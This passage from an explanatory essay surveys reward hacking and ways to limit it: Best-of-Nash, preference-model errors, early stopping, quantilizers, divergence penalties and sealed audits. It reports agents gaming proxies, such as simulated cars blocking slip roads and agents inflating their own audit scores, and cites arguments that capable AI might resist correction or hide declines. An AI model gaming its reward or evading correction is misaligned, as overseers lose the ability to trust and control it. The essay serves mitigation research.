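3. A standard optimisation program finds the mix of answers whose lowest win rate against any of the *N* is as high as possible.
4. The algorithm draws one answer at random from that mix.

If the answers were A, B and C from the circle plus a fourth that loses to all of them, the algorithm would choose A, B and C a third of the time each and never choose the fourth.

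To compare the two techniques, Hosseini and colleagues trained a reward model and a preference model from the same network on the same human comparisons. Each then chose among 128 answers per prompt, and a language model judged the chosen answer against one that people had preferred:

| Selection method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Random answer | 47.0% |
| Highest reward score (Best-of-N) | 64.0% |
| Best-of-Nash | 68.0% |

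The four-point advantage could be chance if this test used 100 prompts, as the main experiments did for each dataset. The test also doesn't measure reward hacking directly, which would require increasing *N* and checking whether quality falls while the proxy score rises. The closest evidence is a summarising test in which Best-of-Nash's win rate rose from 62.9 percent with one answer to 73.5 percent with 64, without ever declining. This is encouraging, but choosing among 64 answers doesn't apply much optimisation pressure.

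Most of the gain may also come from comparing answers in pairs rather than from the equilibrium. Hosseini and colleagues tried a simpler rule that uses the same preference model and picks the answer with the highest average win rate. It scored 72.5 percent on the summarising test and came within about three points of Best-of-Nash on two other datasets. In 73.8 percent of the samples they checked, one answer beat all 63 others, so the equilibrium consisted of that answer alone. They say, however, that the simpler rule has no guarantee in the remaining samples.

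Their own guarantee limits how often the strongest rival can beat Best-of-Nash in the eyes of real people:

rival's win rate ≤ 1/2 + 1.5 × ε × *C*

Here ε is the preference model's typical error on the language model's ordinary answers, and *C* is 1 divided by the probability of the rarest possible answer. With ten equally likely answers and an error of 0.01, the limit is 65 percent. Hosseini and colleagues prove that no method can do better than a gap proportional to ε × *C*. When answers are selected by reward score, the corresponding gap grows only with the square root of a similar quantity, so poor coverage of the possible answers does more damage when preferences can take any form.

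The theorem's guarantee requires about 212 samples even in the ten-answer example. A language model can write an enormous number of different answers, many of them extremely unlikely, so the guarantee provides almost no assurance about the experiments with 64 or 128 samples.

### Errors that the equilibrium can't see

Researchers differ in how strongly they claim that equilibrium training resists exploitation. Munos and colleagues mention its potential to avoid reward hacking. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) states the motivating idea that equilibrium policies "may be more robust". Cai and colleagues go further, calling the equilibrium policy "resistant to exploitation by competing policies", but they also warn against treating game-theoretic methods as a complete solution or a substitute for human oversight.

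The equilibrium resists rival policies according to the learned preference model, but it doesn't protect against errors in that model. Suppose a fourth answer, D, is long and confident, and people prefer each of A, B and C to it by 70 to 30. If the preference model mistakenly gives D a 51 percent chance against each of them, the equilibrium without a penalty is to answer D every time. This policy wins at least half its contests according to the model, but only 30 percent of those against A, B or C according to people. A strong penalty for leaving the reference policy would reduce the effect, but the contest can't correct the error because the same faulty model scores both players.

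This kind of error is familiar from reward models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that optimisation can produce repetitive, wordy or stylistically exaggerated answers that score well but people judge poorly. Preference models also make many mistakes. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, trained five of them and compared their average verdicts with those of a language model standing in for people. The two disagreed on 24.3 percent of new comparisons, and on 40.6 percent of the tenth of comparisons where the five models differed most.

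Formenti and colleagues also give a reason why preference models might be easier to hack than reward models. If each answer really has a score, a reward model can learn it from every comparison that includes the answer, while an unrestricted preference model has to learn about each pair separately. With 100 answers and the same amount of data, their upper limit on the largest error is about six times as high for the preference model as for the reward model. Real preference models generalise from one pair to another, so the difference may be much smaller in practice.

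One response is to search for these errors deliberately. Formenti and colleagues trained two language models to play a different game, in which one writes answers that make the five preference models disagree and the other writes answers that prevent disagreement. The share of comparisons with both high disagreement and a wrong verdict rose from 4.4 to 9.6 percent, which gives developers more useful cases to send to human judges. The researchers haven't yet shown that correcting those cases makes a preference model harder to exploit. The player that learned to prevent disagreement also wrote good answers, which the judge preferred to a Nash-trained model's in 54.9 percent of comparisons.

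Ahmed and colleagues instead change the equilibrium. They worry about "fragile consensus", in which a policy depends on margins too small to distinguish from noise. Suppose a preference model estimates that answer A beats answer B by 52 to 48, while B beats C and C beats A, each by 80 to 20. The equilibrium gives A and B about 48 percent each and C about 3 percent. If B in fact narrowly beats A, then B beats both alternatives, and the right policy is to answer B every time. The mistake does little harm here, since B would beat the mixed policy only 52 percent of the time, but larger errors do more.

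In their version, the opponent chooses the preference probabilities as well as its answers, within a fixed distance of the learned probabilities. The trained policy then has to do well even if the preference model is wrong by that much. On 60 small games built around a near tie, this training raised the worst-case payoff every time, by an average of 0.016 to 0.049 depending on the distance allowed, where a certain win is worth 1. Policies trained to withstand large errors did worse than ordinary Nash-trained policies when the errors were small. In a summarising task, outside language models chose the new policy over an ordinary Nash-trained one 58 to 73 percent of the time in five of six tests, and the sixth was a tie.

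This protects against errors only up to the chosen size, so someone still has to estimate how wrong the preference model could be. The allowed range is also built around people's stated preferences, which can be mistaken. If 60 percent of people choose a confident false answer over a hesitant true one, even a perfect preference model will lead the equilibrium policy to give the false answer every time.

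## Limiting the optimiser and protecting the measurement

Errors in a preference model carry over to an equilibrium based on it, just as errors in a formula carry over to a maximised score. Developers who can't remove those errors can still limit the damage by restraining the optimiser. They can also deny the agent access to the instrument that measures it.

### Stopping at the edge

Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its occupancies, and a reward function is a direction. In a finite environment, the points fill a polytope, a flat-faced solid whose corners are deterministic policies. Karwowski and colleagues use this shape to explain why training on a proxy often helps at first and then does harm.

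Suppose training starts inside the polytope and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, the true reward also rises at first. When training reaches a face of the polytope, it has to turn and move along that face. The new direction still raises the proxy, but more slowly, and may lower the true reward. Each later face forces another turn away from the proxy's own direction, so the risk of lowering the true reward grows as training continues.

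This leads to a stopping rule. If the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy, a step at an angle φ to the proxy is at most φ + θ away from the true reward's direction. Such a step can lower the true reward only if that sum exceeds 90 degrees. Training should therefore stop as soon as

proxy gain per unit of distance < sin(θ) × the steepest possible gain

Take the faulty instrument that records a defector's gain as 7 instead of 5, and one program that controls both players. The measured totals are then 6 for mutual cooperation, 7 for exploitation and 2 for mutual defection. This proxy is about 27 degrees from the true total, so training should stop when the proxy rises at less than 46 percent of its steepest rate. The program starts by choosing at random:

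| Stage | Mutual cooperation | One exploits the other | Mutual defection | Measured total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25% | 50% | 25% | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| First face reached | 29% | 71% | 0% | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Full optimisation | 0% | 100% | 0% | 7 | 5 |

Until it reaches the first face, training mostly eliminates mutual defection, which scores lowest on both measures. After that, training can raise the proxy only by replacing cooperation with exploitation. The proxy then rises at 20 percent of its steepest rate, so the rule stops training at that face. If the designers had assumed an angle of only 10 degrees, the threshold would have been 17 percent and training would have continued to the end.

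Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in grid worlds, trees and randomly generated environments, with proxies at various distances from the true reward. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of about 30,000 cases. The rule prevented every fall, but on average it gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment. It stops optimisation when any possible true reward within the angle could fall, and the actual true reward is often still rising at that point. That is a lot to lose when most cases have no fall to prevent, unless a fall would be disastrous.

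The rule also needs a reliable limit on θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it with a trusted but expensive evaluation, such as expert judgement. They also suggest using the rule to decide when to collect more information about the true reward, so stopping could be temporary. For a reward built from players' reports, an estimate made while everyone was honest could become useless once someone starts to lie.

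### Choosing at random from the best trusted actions

A *quantilizer* limits how selective the agent can be. It takes a trusted distribution of actions, such as the ones people would choose, ranks them by the proxy, and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. Jessica Taylor proposed the method at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of drawing from the trusted distribution. For example, choosing from the top tenth makes no action more than ten times as likely, so expected harm can rise at most tenfold.

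Suppose one in 10,000 of the offers that human negotiators make would ruin the other party, and the proxy ranks those offers highest. An agent that maximises the proxy would make a ruinous offer every time. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would make one at most once in 1,000 offers, and one with *q* = 0.01 at most once in 100.

The text generator from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* shows how much the choice of *q* matters. Its rare third output has the highest reward and the lowest acceptability. A quantilizer would choose as follows:

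| *q* | First output | Second output | Third output | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary behaviour) | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 96% | 0% | 4% | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.04 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.65 |
| 0.02 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |

Moderate selection improves on ordinary behaviour because it mostly removes the mediocre second output, but stronger selection concentrates on the bad one. A designer who didn't know how acceptable each output really was couldn't tell from the proxy how much selection would start to make results worse.

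Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out when quantilization has a useful guarantee. If the proxy never understates the true value and overstates it by an average of *k* on trusted behaviour, it overstates the quantilizer's value by at most *k*/*q*. If the proxy can also understate the true value, those errors can cancel large overstatements in the average. For example, a proxy that is 99 too high for one action in a hundred and 1 too low for the rest has an average error of zero, but a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could choose only the overrated action. If the errors have no limit in either direction, only imitating the trusted behaviour has any guarantee.

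Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of people as the trusted behaviour. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to travel forwards, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forwards. An ordinary reinforcement learner gamed the proxy in every task, and the quantilizers got better true scores than it did. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 also clearly beat simple imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. The theory offered a guarantee for only one of the three tasks, a pinball game where imitation did better. It didn't fully apply because Carey's quantilizers had only samples of human play to learn from and imitated the best of them imperfectly.

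A more serious problem for cooperation is that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, as MIRI acknowledges. If an agent makes ten separate choices with *q* = 0.1, some sequences can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the trusted distribution. The agent could instead apply the limit once, to its whole policy. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions and gives an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, so the calculation isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. It's less clear how to build such an agent from a neural network, and a commenter on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, describes training a quantilizer as an open problem.

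### Penalising distance from a reference policy

Developers can also let the agent optimise freely but penalise it for departing from trusted behaviour. *Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, bases this penalty on the definition of hacking described earlier, in which the proxy has a positive correlation *r* with the true reward under a reference policy and hacking means earning less true reward than that policy.

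In one test environment, a few autonomous cars drive among simulated human drivers, and the true objective is to shorten everyone's journey. Average speed is a sensible proxy because journeys are usually shorter when traffic moves faster. But cars trained on average speed learn to block the motorway's slip roads, which keeps traffic on the motorway moving freely while the drivers behind the blockage wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation between average speed and journey time in ordinary traffic didn't reveal the problem.

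To measure how far a policy has moved, Laidlaw and colleagues use the *chi-squared divergence*, χ². For each state and action, it takes the new policy's occupancy divided by the reference policy's, minus 1, and averages this over what the new policy does. A policy that does only half of what the reference policy did, but twice as often, has a divergence of 1. Their theorem then gives a lower limit on the true improvement:

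true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²))

Both gains are measured in standard deviations under the reference policy. With a correlation of 0.8, a divergence of 1 and a proxy gain of 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a tighter limit:

true gain ≥ *r* × proxy gain − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²)

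For the same numbers this gives 0.8. A policy's proxy gain can never exceed the square root of its divergence, so a gain of 1 is the most that a divergence of 1 allows. All of the policy's movement has gone into raising the proxy, which leaves no room for a harmful change that the proxy misses. The guarantees shrink when the policy moves further for the same proxy gain:

| Divergence χ² | True gain guaranteed by *Correlated Proxies* | True gain guaranteed by Liu and colleagues |
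|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 2.78 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −0.24 |

Both limits reach zero at the same divergence, whatever the correlation and the proxy gain. The tighter limit guarantees larger improvements than the earlier one, but it doesn't show any additional policies to be safe.

These limits also apply to a quantilizer, whose divergence is at most 1/*q* − 1. Suppose the proxy's scores are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.8 with the true reward. Choosing from the top fifth raises the proxy by 1.40 standard deviations, which is more than the 1.2 needed to guarantee an improvement. Choosing from the top tenth raises it by 1.75, just short of the 1.8 needed.

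Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents in five environments and compared their median true rewards, where higher is better:

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, penalty on actions | Proxy, penalty on occupancies | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
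| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | 16.94 | – |

Unrestricted training on the proxy did worse than the reference policy every time, while training with the penalty on occupancies always did better. A penalty on actions compares only what the agent does in each state, so it can miss where those actions lead. In the insulin task, giving slightly less insulin each time was a small change in actions, but it moved the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two penalties are the same.

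The usual penalty for chatbots, called KL divergence, grows with the logarithm of how much more likely an output has become. An output that has become a hundred times as likely adds about 5 under KL and about 100 under chi-squared. Chi-squared therefore penalises rare, strange outputs much more heavily, and in the chatbot test it gave a slightly higher true reward than KL, 16.94 compared with 16.81.

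Liu and colleagues point out that the strength of the penalty in the experiments was chosen by checking the true reward, which a developer couldn't do in practice. Their own method trains the agent against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. In the same five environments, it had better worst-case results than the earlier method and remained competitive on the actual true reward. But the worst case still depends on the assumed correlation, which they set by trial at values from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. They say there is no principled way to choose the best value.

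Liu and colleagues also found that agents trained with the earlier method still visited some situations the reference policy never reached. The program that estimated the divergence failed to detect these visits because it had received too little training, and training it more greatly reduced the problem. No correlation can guarantee good behaviour in situations the reference policy never reaches. Liu and colleagues left runs that reached such situations out of the average rewards and reported their frequency separately, so the averages may make the policies look safer than they are.

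Another approach reduces the reward wherever it looks unreliable. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, lowers the weight of a reward when several value estimates disagree about it, or when the people rating it do. This reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6 percent in simulated tasks with synthetic raters. The method relies on disagreement to detect error, so it would miss the faulty instrument in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because that instrument records 7 every time. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* notes more generally that reducing optimisation pressure doesn't repair an unreliable reward.

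### A measurement the agent can't touch

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, protect the measurement instead. They study agents that are rewarded for getting better at predicting their experience. Such an agent can cheat by choosing experiences that make its progress look good. Mittal and Gupta therefore measure its errors on a *sealed audit*, a fixed set of test cases that it can't select, alter or inspect. The reward at each step is the fall in the audit error, so it is negative when the error rises.

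Suppose the error goes from 5 to 3, up to 4 and then down to 2. The rewards are 2, −1 and 2, which add up to 3, the difference between the first error and the last. The intermediate values always cancel, so the agent can't earn more than its net improvement on the audit. If the designers didn't penalise increases in error, the total would be 4, and the agent could earn reward forever by repeatedly forgetting something and relearning it.

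A real audit has a limited number of test cases, so its measured error can differ from the error on all the cases it represents. Let Δ be the largest such difference for any model the agent could become. The total reward then exceeds the true improvement by at most 2Δ, however long training lasts, because the total depends only on the first and last measurements. With errors between 0 and 1, a thousand possible models and 10,000 test cases, 2Δ is about 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. Mittal and Gupta checked the core of the proof by computer.

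Their experiments show how badly the guarantee fails without its conditions:

- **The agent chooses the test.** When they scored the agent on its own stream of experience, it appeared to improve by about 30 units, compared with about 0.7 on the sealed audit.
- **The agent trains on the test.** On an audit of 24 cases, the agent appeared to improve by 2.39 while actually getting worse by 1.50.
- **The agent sees too many results.** An attacker who could only submit changes and read the scores overstated its progress by 3.24, nearly twice the permitted error of 1.64. Rounding the scores or giving out only one final score stopped the attack.

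For choosing what to learn next, the method was only slightly better than picking tasks at random, with 38.7 percent accuracy compared with 37.6. Its strength is that it can't reward imaginary progress. Mittal and Gupta acknowledge that this doesn't establish whether the audit captures everything a developer cares about.

### Whether a cooperation score can be sealed

The proof requires the audit score to depend only on the agent being tested. Cooperation scores often depend on partners who change, and this lets an agent earn reward for repairing damage it caused. Suppose evaluators use the joint payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma and reward each change in an agent's move by its immediate effect, given what the partner is doing:

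| Event | Joint payoff | Agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both players cooperate | 6 | – |
| The agent defects | 5 | −1 |
| The partner retaliates | 2 | none |
| The agent cooperates again | 5 | +3 |
| The partner forgives it | 6 | none |

The agent earns 2 from every quarrel, although the players end up where they started. If the evaluators also counted the partner's moves in the agent's reward, the total would be zero. But the partner would then control part of that reward and could demand favours in return for cooperating.

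A sealed test of cooperation seems possible if the evaluators supply the partners. They could build a hidden collection of games and partner programs, set the payoffs themselves, and restart every partner from the same state for each test. The partners could still learn and retaliate during a game, because with a fixed learning rule the score would still depend only on the agent's policy. Gallego's attacking programs edited the game, so the evaluators would also need to prevent that. The final vote in the Democratic AI experiments was close to a sealed test, since new participants judged a finished rule that had not been trained on their votes.

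Such a test would show improvement only with the partners and games it included. Once the agent is in use, real people respond to it, change their fallbacks and decide what to report. A score that tracks their actual welfare can't be independent of the agent, because the agent is meant to affect their welfare. Neither a sealed test nor a live measurement solves the whole problem, but using a sealed test for training and separate live checks for monitoring would probably be safer than rewarding the agent on live reports.

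### What happens with several agents

These methods have hardly been tested with several agents. Karwowski and colleagues, Carey, Singha, and Mittal and Gupta all used single learners. The traffic environment in *Correlated Proxies* comes closest, but its human drivers follow a fixed model and don't learn to exploit the autonomous cars. Heitzig and Potham's simulation of soft maximisation had one robot and one person. Nash-MD penalises a policy for moving away from a reference policy and trains it against an opponent that also learns, but in a zero-sum contest between answers.

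Limits that work for one agent may be weaker in a group. Suppose a price war starts only if two negotiators both make a reckless move, and each human negotiator independently does so once in 1,000 deals, so that one deal in a million starts a price war. If quantilizers with *q* = 0.1 replace both people, each can make the reckless move ten times as often, so price wars can become a hundred times as common. With *n* agents, the factor can reach 10ⁿ. To prevent this, the designers would have to limit the group's joint policy, which is difficult when the agents have different owners.

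The other parties can also change what the trusted behaviour is worth. A quantilizer's guarantee assumes that an action is equally harmful whether the agent or a person takes it. But a generous offer that is safe among strangers may become harmful once partners know that the agent makes it often. Similarly, a distance penalty treats the proxy as a fixed function of states and actions. If a partner starts to exaggerate its gains, the same behaviour earns a higher score while the penalty stays the same.

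### The case for a limit in principle

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers of general-purpose AI need a limit on optimisation as a matter of principle. A trained model never satisfies its training objective exactly, because its capacity, data and computing time are finite. The objective is also only a proxy for what the developers want. El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that whether the gap between the proxy and the true goal becomes harmful under strong optimisation depends on the tails of the gap's distribution. Nobody can measure those tails without writing down the true goal. Developers can't do that, so they can't know in advance where further optimisation starts to do harm.

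Maier and colleagues think the worst case, in which more optimisation steadily lowers the true value, is a plausible default for such systems. They add that capable agents tend to acquire resources and resist correction, because both help with almost any goal, so passing the breaking point could lead to a permanent loss of control. They propose stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity to limit how far it can optimise.

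The argument for caution is strong if the harm would be irreversible, since developers couldn't learn from going too far. The claim about the default is weaker, because not knowing how heavy the tails are doesn't make heavy tails likely, and the two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked mostly light-tailed. Even if developers couldn't have predicted a decline, they may also be able to notice it during training by comparing the proxy with occasional expert judgements. Maier and colleagues would reply that a sufficiently capable system might hide the decline or prevent developers from correcting it.

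Not knowing where the breaking point is also makes the limit hard to set, because nobody can be sure that a given limit lies below it. A lower limit is still safer than a higher one, but the argument can't show how much each reduction improves safety. The right limit also changes as measurement improves. Karwowski and colleagues cite Gao, Schulman and Hilton's finding that true quality falls less steeply when the reward model is larger or has more training data. A fixed limit could therefore be needlessly strict for a good proxy and too loose for a bad one.

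Limits can reduce performance, as the loss of 10 to 44 percent under early stopping shows. But in all five environments in *Correlated Proxies*, the penalised agents did better on the true objective than the unrestricted ones, and the limit reduced only the proxy score. A developer whose income depends on that score, for example because customers choose models by benchmark results, would still see the limit as a loss.

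Competition makes this worse. If one developer accepts a limit and its rivals don't, it may lose customers to systems with higher scores, while everyone is still exposed to any risks from the rivals' systems. The developers may then be in a social dilemma themselves, which is a reason to make the limit a common rule, not an argument against having one.

A common rule needs something that outsiders can check. They could probably verify a cap on model size or training more easily than an angle or a correlation, because both of those are measured against a true reward that nobody can write down. But the cap would be a crude way to limit harmful optimisation, because it would also hold back systems whose objectives are easy to measure. Developers would also have an incentive to get more optimisation out of each permitted unit of training, so the cap could itself be subject to Goodhart's law.
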